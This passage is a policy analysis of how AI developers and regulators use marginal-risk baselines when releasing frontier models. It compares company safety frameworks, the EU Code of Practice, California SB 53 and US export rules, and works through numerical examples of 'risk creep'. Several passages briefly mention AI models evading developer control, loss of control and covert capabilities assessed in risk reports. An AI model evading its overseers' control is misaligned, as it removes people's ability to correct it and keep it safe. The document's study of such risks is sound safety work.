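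These statements are compatible, but they leave the appendix's status unclear. Its main promises take effect once Anthropic has a highly capable model or will "imminently" develop one, and the company has not said which future models it means or when it expects them. According to Zinner, Anthropic is still evaluating the implications. If such a model is close, Anthropic will soon have to decide whether it has a clear lead and whether all its competitors are safe. If neither is true, it has made no promise to delay.

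### How Anthropic reports overall and marginal risk

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. For each kind of catastrophe, the company must analyse the residual risk after its safeguards, which it calls "absolute risk", and explain whether the benefits justify that risk. It also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' systems. This partly solves a problem with post-AI baselines, which is that a company could report the small risk its model adds and leave out the total.

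Anthropic uses "marginal risk analysis" to mean an argument that its own systems are relatively less risky after accounting for the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Calling those risks unavoidable assumes part of the conclusion, because some of them come from companies that may be citing Anthropic's systems to justify their own.

The company must say more if it judges the industry-wide risk from systems like its own to be high and justifies going ahead partly on marginal risk. It then has to report:

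- what it knows about competitors' capabilities and safeguards
- how the comparison affected its risk assessment
- the benefits of keeping its existing models or developing better ones
- what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation

Normally the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy approve a Risk Report. If marginal risk plays a "major role" in the decision, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report too. Williams and colleagues describe no other competitor provision that involves the board in this way. The extra approval makes the marginal risk argument harder to use, which is probably good because the people who benefit from the argument are tempted to use it.

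The policy has some gaps. Anthropic decides for itself whether industry-wide risk is "high" and whether the argument played a major role or only a partial one. The extra approval applies to the periodic report, not to each release, so Anthropic might release a model between reports before the board has considered the argument. The policy requires outside review only if the trust asks for it, or if the report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has redacted information that readers need to judge the risk.

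### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon

The other four companies have no clause as explicit as OpenAI's, but a rival's model can still affect what safeguards they require. The table shows the policies as of October 2025, when Williams and colleagues compared them, and companies revise them often.

| Company | Provision | What a rival's model can change |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May adjust recommended security if a model's capabilities are not "meaningfully different" from those of public models with weaker security | How well the company protects a model from theft |
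| Meta | A model reaches the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario | Whether the model reaches the threshold |
| Microsoft | Considers a model's uplift over available tools, including open-weight models | Whether the model has a dangerous capability, and at what level |
| Amazon | Looks for material uplift beyond public research or existing tools, which might include other models | Whether the model reaches the threshold |

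Google DeepMind has changed its position twice. Its first policy, in May 2024, did not mention competitors. In February 2025 it wrote that its adoption of the policy's protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It removed that sentence in September 2025, but kept the provision on security and added that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless the whole industry applies them. This is a fair point about protection against theft, because somebody who can download an equally capable model for free has little reason to steal Google's.

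The provisions at Meta, Microsoft and Amazon apply at an earlier step than OpenAI's. OpenAI first finds that its model is dangerous and then asks whether a rival's release justifies weaker safeguards. Under a test like Meta's, a rival's release can mean that the model never counts as dangerous enough to need the safeguards. The model may end up just as weakly protected, but the company has nothing to acknowledge publicly because it hasn't lowered a requirement.

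Meta has the strictest wording. It defines "uniquely enabling" to mean that the catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Suppose two companies each have a model that would be enough for a certain attack. If both release their models, removing one would not prevent the attack, because the other would still be available, so neither is uniquely enabling. Yet the attack would be impossible if both companies held back. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applies the definition in practice, and Meta may well interpret it more cautiously than this.

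When Meta decides how to release a model below the critical threshold, it also weighs the model's benefits, which could lead it to accept weaker safeguards. Other companies compare their models with Meta's, so its decision could give them grounds to relax their safeguards too.

Anthropic avoids part of this problem with a fixed baseline. A model crosses the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons if it could replace rare specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A rival's release could still affect how Anthropic responds to a model that crosses the threshold.

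### Whether companies have used these provisions

It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used its clause. Its policy requires a public acknowledgement, so a formal use should leave a record. But if the Safety Advisory Group gave weight to rivals' weak safeguards in its ordinary reviews, OpenAI might not announce that separately.

Anthropic's 2026 rewrite is the closest known example of a company using such a policy. Anthropic withdrew promises about future safeguards because it expected that competitors might not match them. It did not cite a particular rival and lower a safeguard already in operation, as its old footnote would have allowed. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while others go ahead without strong protections, "has not yet arisen". It therefore acted on a forecast, whereas OpenAI's clause requires confirmation that a rival's unsafe system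 exists.

Anthropic's Risk Reports suggest that the company has not relied on marginal risk. The February 2026 report argued that the catastrophic risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models was low, and METR (2026) reviewed this as a claim about Anthropic's own models. The second report, in August, rated no category of risk above "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. The misalignment chapter of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. None of the eight is about competitors, and a company that can defend a low rating has little need to cite them. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research with the models of mid-July was low.

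Thinking Machines used marginal risk as part of its case for releasing Inkling, but it did not use the argument to remove safeguards from a model already in use.

In the most recent case, by contrast, Anthropic delayed releases to improve its safeguards. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers were not good enough for them. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported that researchers would have six more weeks to improve the safeguards, and that Amodei might extend the delay in January. The company had also limited employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

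Anthropic did not make its six-week delay conditional on rivals doing the same, so a developer can keep to a higher standard even where its policy doesn't firmly promise a delay. But six weeks is short, and the delay doesn't show what the company would do if a less careful rival took a long lead. Johnson noted that Amodei also suggested Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it, and that he meant the delay to encourage others to call for a broader halt.

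### The defence, and what the policies leave out

Safeguards can be expensive and slow to build, and they may achieve little once people who want to misuse AI have an equally good model that lacks them. In the invented example, the company's safeguards reduce total harm by only $9 million a year. If they cost $20 million a year, the money might do more good elsewhere, perhaps by helping hospitals and power companies resist attacks made with any model.

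This is a good argument for spending money where it reduces the most risk, but a weaker one for the clauses as written, because none of them requires the company to spend what it saves on other protection. Anthropic came closest in its old footnote, where it promised to invest in making the case for regulation. Under its current policy, it only has to report what it has done to raise awareness and encourage regulation, and only when it relies on marginal risk.

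Anthropic defends its rewritten policy by arguing that if careful companies stop and careless ones continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful ones will lose their ability to do safety research. Williams and Freund largely accept this. They would rather have a company admit what it won't do alone than keep a promise it expects to break, or use an escape clause that rewards it for understating its marginal risk. But they worry that other companies will treat the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding comparable transparency. They also argue that if the real problem is a lack of coordination, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it had by early 2026.

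The argument from cost also leaves out the commercial benefits of being safe. Williams and colleagues list customers' trust, recruitment, protection from scandal and a head start on future regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. This is one executive's account of his own company's influence, but if it is even partly right, a company that drops a safeguard loses some of its appeal to recruits and puts less pressure on its rivals to improve.

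Williams and colleagues found that none of the policies explained how a company would make three judgements: whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold, whether the rival's safeguards are really weaker, and whether relaxing its own safeguards would leave total risk about the same. They also found no explanation of how the company would deal with the difficulties of making these judgements. OpenAI's "rigorously confirm" is the strongest wording, but OpenAI doesn't specify who would test the rival's model, what access they would need or how much error it would tolerate.

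A company can misjudge even its own safeguards. In the August report, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers that it had failed to notice for eleven months, and it revised its earlier assessment of chemical and biological risk for the worse. Anthropic had full access to those classifiers, and it would have far less information about a competitor's.

A usable clause would need to name the tests, put a number on the largest acceptable increase in risk and set a date to review the decision. Someone outside the company would also need to check the comparison. Embedded evaluators might be able to do this. Anthropic has given METR, SecureBio and Accenture employee-like access to its models, and Amodei notes that a White House accord recommends similar steps across the industry. An evaluator with that access at two companies could compare their safeguards and report which was stronger, if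 both companies let it use what it had learned.

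## Laws and codes that set a baseline

A company that writes its own safety policy can choose what to compare its models with. Public rules limit that choice, but they do not all use the same baseline.

A hypothetical case makes the differences easier to see. A large company has trained a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. On every test of dangerous ability, it does exactly as well as the best open-weight model, which a rival trained using 3 × 10²⁶ operations and has already published. Either model can give a novice expert-level help with a biological weapon, of a kind that no website or textbook offers. The company wants to offer its model in Europe and the United States but has not decided whether to publish the weights.

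### Lighter checks for models that resemble a safe one

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed extra duties on companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies can use the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues led the work on its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to a small number of providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called it the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure their models.

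A company that signs the code may release a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Some checks are lighter if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The company makes this comparison separately for each type of risk, such as cyberattacks or loss of control.

The reference model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or its developer has completed the full risk assessment, found the risks acceptable and sent a report to the EU's AI Office.
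2. The company knows enough about it. The code takes this for granted if the company built the model itself, or if it has everything it would need to do the full assessment, including the weights.
3. There is no other good reason to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model has its own conditions to meet:

1. The company foresees no materially different way in which it could cause harm.
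2. It scores no higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases in ability that don't materially raise the risk.
3. No known difference between the models, for example in their design or safeguards, could be expected to raise the risk materially.

The company must leave a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty and explain to the AI Office how both models meet the conditions.

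A model that qualifies no longer needs independent outsiders to test it before release. The company also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access to it afterwards, or publish a summary of its risk report. If the model qualifies for every risk the company has identified, the company can skip the six-monthly updates to the AI Office on its most capable models. The company must still assess the risks itself, add safeguards where necessary and report serious incidents.

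The invented model's developer cannot get this relief by citing the rival model, because a freely downloadable model that helps novices make biological weapons can hardly serve as a safe reference. A dangerous rival helps to justify a release in the usual marginal risk argument, but under this part of the code only a safe model can lighten the checks.

OpenAI would also have had difficulty meeting the conditions for gpt-oss. Its own o3 was already on the market and had outscored the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology, so the benchmark condition would have been easy to meet with o3 as the comparison. But o3 was closed, and the code lists a model's release strategy and how easily attackers can remove its guardrails among the sources of risk. Open weights would therefore probably have counted as a material difference. DeepSeek R1 was open, but the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored higher on three of OpenAI's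 four biology tests, and OpenAI would have had to argue that those increases were minor.

Lighter checks make sense in some cases, such as for a smaller version of a model that outsiders have already tested thoroughly. But most of the dropped requirements are outside checks, which might have shown that the company was wrong to call the two models similar. A model that qualifies for lighter checks may also become the reference for the next one, so minor increases in risk could add up.

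If a reference model turns out not to be safe, the company has six months to find another or complete the checks it skipped. This may work for a closed model, but it helps little once the weights are public.

### Security for models weaker than a public one

The code uses a much looser comparison for security, which covers protection against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. A model is exempt from the security commitment if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" whose weights anyone can download. This is a post-AI baseline that rises as more capable open models are released. The open model doesn't have to be safe, and its developer needn't have signed the code.

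The hypothetical model is equal to its rival, not inferior, so the company must protect the weights until it publishes or deletes them. If the rival releases a slightly stronger open model a month later, the company no longer has to protect the weights, even though its own model is just as dangerous.

The exemption presumably has the same rationale as Google DeepMind's similar provision. That rationale is a good argument about theft but a poor one about sabotage. The code's security measures include checking training data for signs of tampering, and a secretly sabotaged model can harm its users no matter how many better models are available.

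The code also doesn't define "inferior". A model could be weaker than the best open model overall but stronger in virology, and a company might claim the exemption based on its overall score. A cautious reading would require the model to be weaker in every relevant area. The code supports that reading, since signatories are supposed to interpret its provisions in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks. The code also limits each comparison to a single version of a model, so a company cannot combine one rival's strength in biology with another's in hacking.

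### Whether a rival's model can justify weaker safety measures

Williams and colleagues concluded that the code seems to permit comparison with open models for security, but is less clear about whether companies may compare themselves with competitors on safety. One of them, Markus Anderljung, was a vice-chair of one of the groups behind the code, so the doubt probably does not come from a careless reading.

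The uncertainty arises because each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code names four risks that every company must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each, the company must define measurable tiers of model capability and explain how using those tiers keeps the risk acceptable.

A tier based on capability can still contain an implicit comparison, as Meta's "uniquely enable" test does. The code describes the weapons risk as including "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" for malicious actors, but it doesn't specify whether these are the barriers that existed before AI or the ones that remain after a rival's release. The invented model greatly lowers the barriers that existed before AI but hardly changes those that remain after the rival's release.

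The stricter reading is more convincing because the drafters wrote an explicit exemption for security but none for safety, and they allowed lighter safety checks for a model similar to a reference model only when the reference model is itself safe. Under the code, a serious incident involving a similar model can also be a reason for a company to update its own risk report. If criminals used the rival's model in an attack, the company in the example would have to reconsider whether its own model's risks were still acceptable.

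A company that preferred the looser reading would have to defend it to the AI Office, which normally receives the risk report without redactions.

### California's definition of catastrophic risk

California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing "catastrophic risk", follow it, and summarise their assessments of that risk when they release a new frontier model. It does not set a level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back.

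A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

- giving expert-level help to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
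- evading the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes the risk from information that the public can already get "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks, so the term covers gpt-oss and the rival models OpenAI compared it with. An analysis for the California Legislature lists this exclusion among amendments that also removed a requirement for independent audits.

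SB 53's exclusion is close to a pre-AI baseline. A developer can disregard help that people could find in a library or with a search engine, but not help that they could get from another company's chatbot. The complaint that early bioweapons studies ignored Wikipedia would therefore matter under the law, while OpenAI's comparison of gpt-oss with other open models would not fit the exclusion. The invented model's dangerous help is otherwise available only from its rival, so the risk counts in full.

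The law has no cut-off date, so its baseline grows as people publish more, and some of the new material could come from AI. A specialised biological model may be too narrow to count as a foundation model, so a developer could perhaps cite its output as public information. It is also unclear whether a chatbot's answer counts as public information once somebody posts it on an ordinary website. The website is not a foundation model, but accepting it as a separate source would let AI-generated information back into the baseline.

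The exclusion is also limited to information. A model that hacks into a network by itself does more than repeat a published guide. Even in biology, a model might combine facts from a hundred papers into a plan and then help a novice work out why an experiment failed. Even if each fact is public, the assembled plan is arguably not available in a substantially similar form.

A developer might still argue that its model did not "materially contribute" because the attacker could have used a rival's model. The exclusion makes this harder to argue, since the legislature chose not to count foundation models as alternative sources.

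This baseline suits a disclosure law. If a developer reports a risk that its release barely changes, the burden is mostly paperwork, and the public learns how much danger AI has added. The same baseline would be more of a problem in a law that banned releases, because the law could block a useful model while preventing little harm.

The law also applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million chip-hours to train. At roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, close to the chips' theoretical peak for ordinary training, that comes to:

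*2.1 million × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations*

This is less than a tenth of the threshold, so the law would not cover a model like gpt-oss, whatever its abilities. The legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier might one day pose catastrophic risks and need further legislation. By January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of the models and developers covered. That review does not cover the definition of catastrophic risk.

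### New York and the federal government

The same exclusion appears word for word in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

The federal government briefly adopted a very different baseline. In January 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) introduced export controls on the weights of advanced models. According to the National Law Review, the controls did not cover published weights, or any model trained with less computing power than the most advanced published one. The threshold could therefore rise whenever someone published a model trained with more computing power.

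The invented model would have been exempt from the controls because its training took 2 × 10²⁶ operations, fewer than its rival's 3 × 10²⁶. If the rival had used only 1.5 × 10²⁶, the exemption would not have applied, even if each model were as dangerous as before. Computing is easy to count but only a rough guide to danger, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount. A closed model could have been more dangerous than every open one and still have qualified for the exemption.

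The rule used a similar moving limit for companies that trained an open model further. Their version came under the controls if the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of the computing used to train the most advanced open model, whichever was higher. If the rival's model were the most advanced, the limit would have been 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations.

The AI Diffusion Rule never took full effect and is now defunct. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reported that the responsible under secretary had told officials not to enforce it.

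More recent federal efforts have largely left the baseline unsettled. The White House finalised a voluntary review process for AI models in August 2026 but does not plan to publish the text. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* reported that the process apparently leaves out open-weight models. If so, the company in the example could avoid the review by publishing its weights, without comparing its model with anything.

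Congress may also displace the state definitions. *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (Roll Call, 2026) described a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a Senate draft from September that would also override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models. The choice of baseline would matter far more under the Senate draft than in California, because it could decide whether a company may release a model at all.

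### The same model under each rule

The table shows how the hypothetical model fares now and what would change if the rival published a stronger, equally unsafe model trained with more compute.

| Rule | Baseline | Result now | After the rival's stronger release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code: lighter checks | A comparable model with acceptable risks | No relief | No change |
| EU code: security | Any one model with public weights | Company must protect the weights | Exempt |
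| EU code: acceptable risk | Not specified | Matching the rival is probably not enough | Probably no change |
| California, and New York from 2027 | Public sources other than foundation models | Company must assess and report the risk | No change |
| US export rule of 2025 (defunct) | Computing used for the most advanced published model | No control | No control, and larger closed models escape too |

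California's result could change if a scientist published a written guide that gave novices the same help as the model. The information in the guide could then fall under the exclusion, and the company might no longer have to count that part of the risk. The EU's security duty would still apply, because a written guide is not a model with downloadable weights.

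## How small increases add up over repeated releases

When a developer releases a model, it becomes part of the baseline that developers compare the next model against. A rule that allows only a small increase in risk with each release can therefore allow a large total increase over several releases.

### Ten permitted releases

Suppose the best model anyone can download scores 40 on a test of dangerous ability, and a model scoring 70 would be dangerous to release. Suppose also that a rule allows any release that raises the best available score by at most 3 points.

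| Release | Score | Increase over the best available model | Increase over the original 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| 5 | 55 | 3 | 15 |
| 6 | 58 | 3 | 18 |
| 10 | 70 | 3 | 30 |

All ten releases obey the rule, including the one that reaches 70, without any cheating or misread tests. The rule limits the size of each increase but not the number of increases, so it may be sensible for one release and still not limit the total.

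With a fixed baseline of 40, the result depends on the allowance. If developers kept the 3-point limit, the second release would exceed it, because 46 is 6 points above the baseline. Open models would then stay at 43 permanently, which is probably stricter than most people want. If the allowance were 15 points, half the distance to the danger level, the sixth release would be the first to exceed it, with a score of 58, still 12 points below the danger level.

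Equal increases in score can also add very different amounts of harm. Suppose an attack has ten stages, all of which must succeed, and the score is the percentage chance of getting each stage right. The whole attack succeeds about 0.01% of the time at a score of 40 and 0.02% at 43, but 1.8% at 67 and 2.8% at 70. The tenth release adds about ninety times as much risk as the first, though both raise the score by 3 points.

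The Frontier Model Forum, which coined the term "risk creep", described the small increases as compounding. They do compound if the rule limits the percentage increase per release. If each release raises expected harm by 5%, that harm doubles after about 14 releases and is more than eleven times as high after 50. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) warned in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* that using existing models as the baseline "could easily lead to an exponential growth in risk". Under an absolute limit, such as a maximum number of extra deaths per release, risk would still grow, but steadily instead of exponentially.

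Raman and colleagues were most worried about open-weight models because a baseline made of them, unlike one made of closed models, cannot come down again. They described justifying each open release by comparing it with the previous one as a "slippery slope".

### More developers and smaller steps

In 2024, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted that it was unclear whether a company's baseline should include its own models or only those of its competitors. If its own models count, one company can take all ten steps alone. If they don't, a company that has released a model scoring 43 cannot follow it with one scoring 46, because the best rival model still scores 40. But two companies can get past this limit without any agreement. If one releases a model scoring 43 and the other releases one scoring 46, the first can then release one scoring 49.

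The best available score can also rise faster when there are more developers. One developer that releases a model every six months needs about five years for ten releases, while five developers that each keep that pace and take turns need only one. The increases add up this quickly only if the developers build on each other's releases. If all five release a model scoring 43 on the same day, the best available score is still 43. The five models may still carry more risk than one, since they may have different strengths and reach different people.

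A developer can also split a large increase across several releases. Suppose a company has trained a model that scores 49, which the rule forbids it to release because the score is 9 points above the best available model. The company could release an early version that scores 43, another a few weeks later that scores 46, and then the finished model. All three releases comply, yet the public still gets the model the rule was meant to block. This could happen even if the company doesn't intend to evade the rule, because frequent small updates are normal in software.

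Small steps can be useful if defenders have time to act between them. Thinking Machines Lab recommends releasing a powerful model in stages, from limited access through the company's servers to monitored general access and perhaps eventually open weights. Defenders can look for weaknesses at each stage, and the developer can stop before publishing the weights. A series of open-weight releases a few weeks apart has neither advantage.

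A 3-point limit also requires a test that can detect a 3-point difference. If two models each answer a separate set of 100 questions, a model that is really 6 points better will appear to be at most 3 points better about a third of the time. These errors may not cancel out over many releases. A developer may delay or retest a model that scores unexpectedly high but release one that scores unexpectedly low, and the underestimated model then becomes part of the baseline. Williams and colleagues think safety standards are more likely to erode if companies assess marginal risk inaccurately.

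The baseline for open models has already moved. In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with models that included Kimi K2. In July 2026, Thinking Machines compared Inkling with models that included the newer Kimi K2.5. Each company concluded that its release would add little risk, and both may have been right. But neither finding measures how much more dangerous open models became in the eleven months between them.

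Thinking Machines Lab supported its conclusion by noting that people could already download comparable or stronger models, and that defenders already had to deal with them. It also said its approach would have to change as its models approached the frontier. It plans to publish a more detailed policy that includes conditions for stopping.

### Slow creep and sudden races

Williams and colleagues distinguish risk creep, which they call a "boiling frog" dynamic, from a "race to the bottom". In a race, one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly drop theirs to avoid falling behind, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry.

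An example with five equally capable models, each from a different company, shows how this could happen. Each year 20 people try to misuse each model, and safeguards stop 18 of them, so 10 people in total get dangerous help. One company then removes its safeguards. All 20 of its own misusers now get help, and half of the 72 people stopped by the other companies' safeguards switch to its model. Including the 8 people who still get help from the other models, the total rises from 10 to 64. If the other four companies then remove their safeguards, each adds 9 more people, and all 100 get help.

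The company that started the race caused the largest increase, but the four that followed added another 36 people. Each of the four could say that it had added only nine. Their defence would be much stronger if everyone the safeguards stopped had switched immediately, because the first company would then have raised the total to 100 and the others would have added nothing.

OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, but sets no minimum level of protection. If an even less careful company appeared later, OpenAI could lower its safeguards again, provided it met the other conditions of its competitor clause.

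A race could start even if no company were careless. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warned that if companies took into account the systems they expected competitors to build, each might act recklessly partly because it expected the others to. Anthropic's 2026 rewrite of its policy shows that expectations about competitors can affect a company's actual commitments, although Anthropic kept its existing protections.

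Risk can creep up without anyone being careless or expecting others to be. Creep is also harder to notice, because no single decision looks like the mistake. When a company openly drops a safeguard, journalists and regulators have an event to respond to. Williams and colleagues expect a gradual rise in risk to provoke a less immediate public backlash, though a visible incident could still draw attention to it.

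The two problems also need different solutions. A minimum level of safeguards that applies whatever rivals do would stop a race, but creep would continue if models became more capable while the safeguards stayed the same, because the misuse that got past them would do more harm.

Few people who write about marginal risk dispute that creep could happen. Alaga and Chen, Wallace and colleagues, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and the Forum all warned of it. The Forum's members include companies that use moving baselines.

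These warnings all come from reasoning about how the rule works, not from measurements of how much total risk a series of releases had added. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* lists measuring risk accumulation across the industry as an unsolved problem, and classifies it as a failure to put existing knowledge into practice rather than a lack of scientific agreement. That classification may be too optimistic, since people can agree that risks accumulate and still have no reliable way to add them up.

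### When no developer's share looks large

Marginal risk can also look small because several developers are each capable of causing the same disaster. Stopping one then changes little.

Suppose each of three developers has an 80% chance of building an AI system that could kill everyone. The first such system decides what happens to the world, and there is only a 10% chance that its developer has made it safe enough. The chance of catastrophe with *n* developers is then:

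*chance of catastrophe = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2ⁿ)*

| Number of developers | Chance that somebody builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Any of the three developers could truthfully say that withdrawing alone would reduce the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 percentage points. These three reductions add up to 8.64 points, less than a tenth of the total chance of 89.28%. But if all three developers withdrew, the chance would fall to zero.

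If only two of the three developers agreed to withdraw, the risk would fall by 17.28 points, three times the sum of their individual shares. Each share is the fall in risk when one developer withdraws and the other two carry on, so adding the shares does not give the effect of developers withdrawing together.

The figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They assume that the developers' chances of success are independent and that an extra competitor doesn't make the others hurry. The third developer would add more than 2.88 points if competition led all three to spend less time on safety, and less than that if a shared technical obstacle meant that either all or none of them could build the system.

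Marginal risk understates a developer's absolute risk most when the overall danger is greatest. In the earlier example of two models that each had a 1% chance of causing a loss-of-control event, the second added 0.99 percentage points, almost its whole absolute risk. When disaster is already nearly certain, another dangerous developer adds hardly anything to the total. A rule based only on each developer's marginal share would therefore become more permissive as the overall danger grew.

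Williams and colleagues compare this with a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway. No owner could have prevented the cancer alone, because at least four of the five would have had to protect the worker. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable. Williams and colleagues think AI companies could face similar claims, for example if several models contributed to fake sexual images of the same person.

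Another way to divide the risk is to average what each developer adds over every order in which the three could have started. This gives each developer 29.76 points, and the shares add up to the full 89.28%. The average is more useful for dividing responsibility or costs, but it doesn't predict the effect of one developer withdrawing, which would still lower the risk by 2.88 points.

### What defenders of a moving baseline say

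Defenders of a moving baseline argue that it describes the choice a developer actually has. In the earlier example, the best available model originally scored 40. If other companies have since raised the best score to 61, a careful company whose own model also scores 61 cannot release it under a fixed baseline of 40 and an allowance of 15 points. People who want to misuse AI can still get an equally capable model, so the company loses customers while total risk hardly falls.

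The Frontier Model Forum warned about this handicap. If only careful companies accept the rule, it may even leave more of the market to careless ones.

Defenders can also argue that the danger level should change over time. If hospitals fix their software and companies that make DNA screen their orders, a model scoring 70 may do less harm than it would have earlier. Under the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published in November 2026, a model crosses a risk threshold when its abilities, its likely misusers and the setting in which people use it together create more risk than society can absorb. By this definition, a model that is too dangerous to release one year could be acceptable later.

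These are strong objections to a fixed baseline as an absolute ban, but they are less persuasive as a defence of the ten releases in the example. The company whose model scores 61 only matches what is available, whereas each of the ten releases was the most capable open model of its time and raised the best score by 3 points. Creep comes from releases that exceed what is already available, so the argument that "it is already available" does not justify the ability they add.

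A stricter rule could let developers match the best available model but not exceed it. Careful companies could then catch up, and the best score would stay at 40 as long as everyone obeyed. The rule would have a serious drawback wherever useful and dangerous abilities improve together, because it would block useful improvements too, and one careless release would still raise the limit for everyone. But risk would creep up much less under a moving baseline if the rule didn't also allow small increases.

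A fixed baseline also doesn't have to block a release. The careful company could release its model because it doesn't raise the best available score, and report at the same time that this score is now 21 points above the fixed baseline. Governments and the industry would then have a reason to take action that covers all developers at once. This answers most of the objection that a fixed baseline handicaps careful companies, but only if somebody acts on the report.

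### Possible remedies

Developers could start by reporting absolute and marginal risk together, as Wallace and colleagues effectively recommended. In the example, the developer of the tenth model would report both an increase of 3 points and a score at the danger level, which would be difficult to ignore. Absolute risk remains hard to estimate, and capability scores are only a rough substitute for it, but they would show readers how much capability had increased over the whole series.

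Requiring a model to pass both tests would give stronger protection. If a release had to add no more than 3 points and also score below 70, the ninth model, at 67, would be the last that developers could release. OpenAI used both kinds of test for gpt-oss. A competitor clause can remove this protection by letting a company relax its absolute limit once a rival has crossed it. If a rival releases an unprotected model that scores 72, the company may be able to argue that weaker safeguards are enough for its own model, which scores 70.

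A dated baseline would make successive reports comparable if developers also named the models in it. Open-weight models are convenient for this because researchers can keep a copy and run it again years later. A company may retire or change a closed model, which would make the original result hard to reproduce.

The tests also become less useful over time. If new models get nearly every question right, their scores stop rising even if the danger keeps increasing. Researchers would need to write harder tests and run the old baseline models on them too.

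Developers might eventually have good reason to choose a new baseline date, for instance if defences had measurably improved. But if they changed the date every year just because newer models had come out, they would again have a moving baseline.

The most direct remedy for creep is a limit on the cumulative increase. In the example, an allowance of 15 points would permit five releases and stop the sixth. But if five companies each had 15 points and counted only the increases from their own releases, together they could raise the best score by 75 points. The limit would therefore have to apply to the best available model, whoever made it. A shared allowance would give each company an incentive to release early, before its rivals used up the remaining points.

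An annual limit for the whole industry would reduce the advantage of splitting one large step into several small ones, because the small steps would all count towards the same total. Someone would have to enforce the limit, since companies that agreed to it could not bind those that hadn't.

Williams and colleagues considered creep especially plausible without a regulator or other body that monitors total risk. Such a body could run the same tests on all leading models at regular intervals, check what people can do with several models together, and collect reports of actual misuse. The UK's AI Security Institute already does part of this by tracking how far open models lag behind closed ones in cyberattack capability. But if both groups improve at the same speed, danger can increase greatly while the gap stays constant.

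Monitoring also has to lead to action. If the outside body found that total risk had become unacceptable, companies could strengthen the safeguards on closed models or withdraw them. For open models, the only options would be to stop further releases or improve society's defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists defences such as DNA screening, isolating parts of computer networks during an attack and keeping offline backups, but it found little concrete evidence of how well they work against harm from AI. This is a good reason to follow Alaga and Chen's advice to prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable.

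The November 2026 framework from Concordia AI and Z.AI takes a different approach and ties precautions to a model's distance from the best closed models:

| Position of the open-weight model | Recommended precautions |
|---|---|
| More capable than the best closed models | The most intensive testing before release, an outside audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
| About as capable | Standardised tests and shared safety guidance |
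| Well below | Simplified tests and self-governance by the community and industry |

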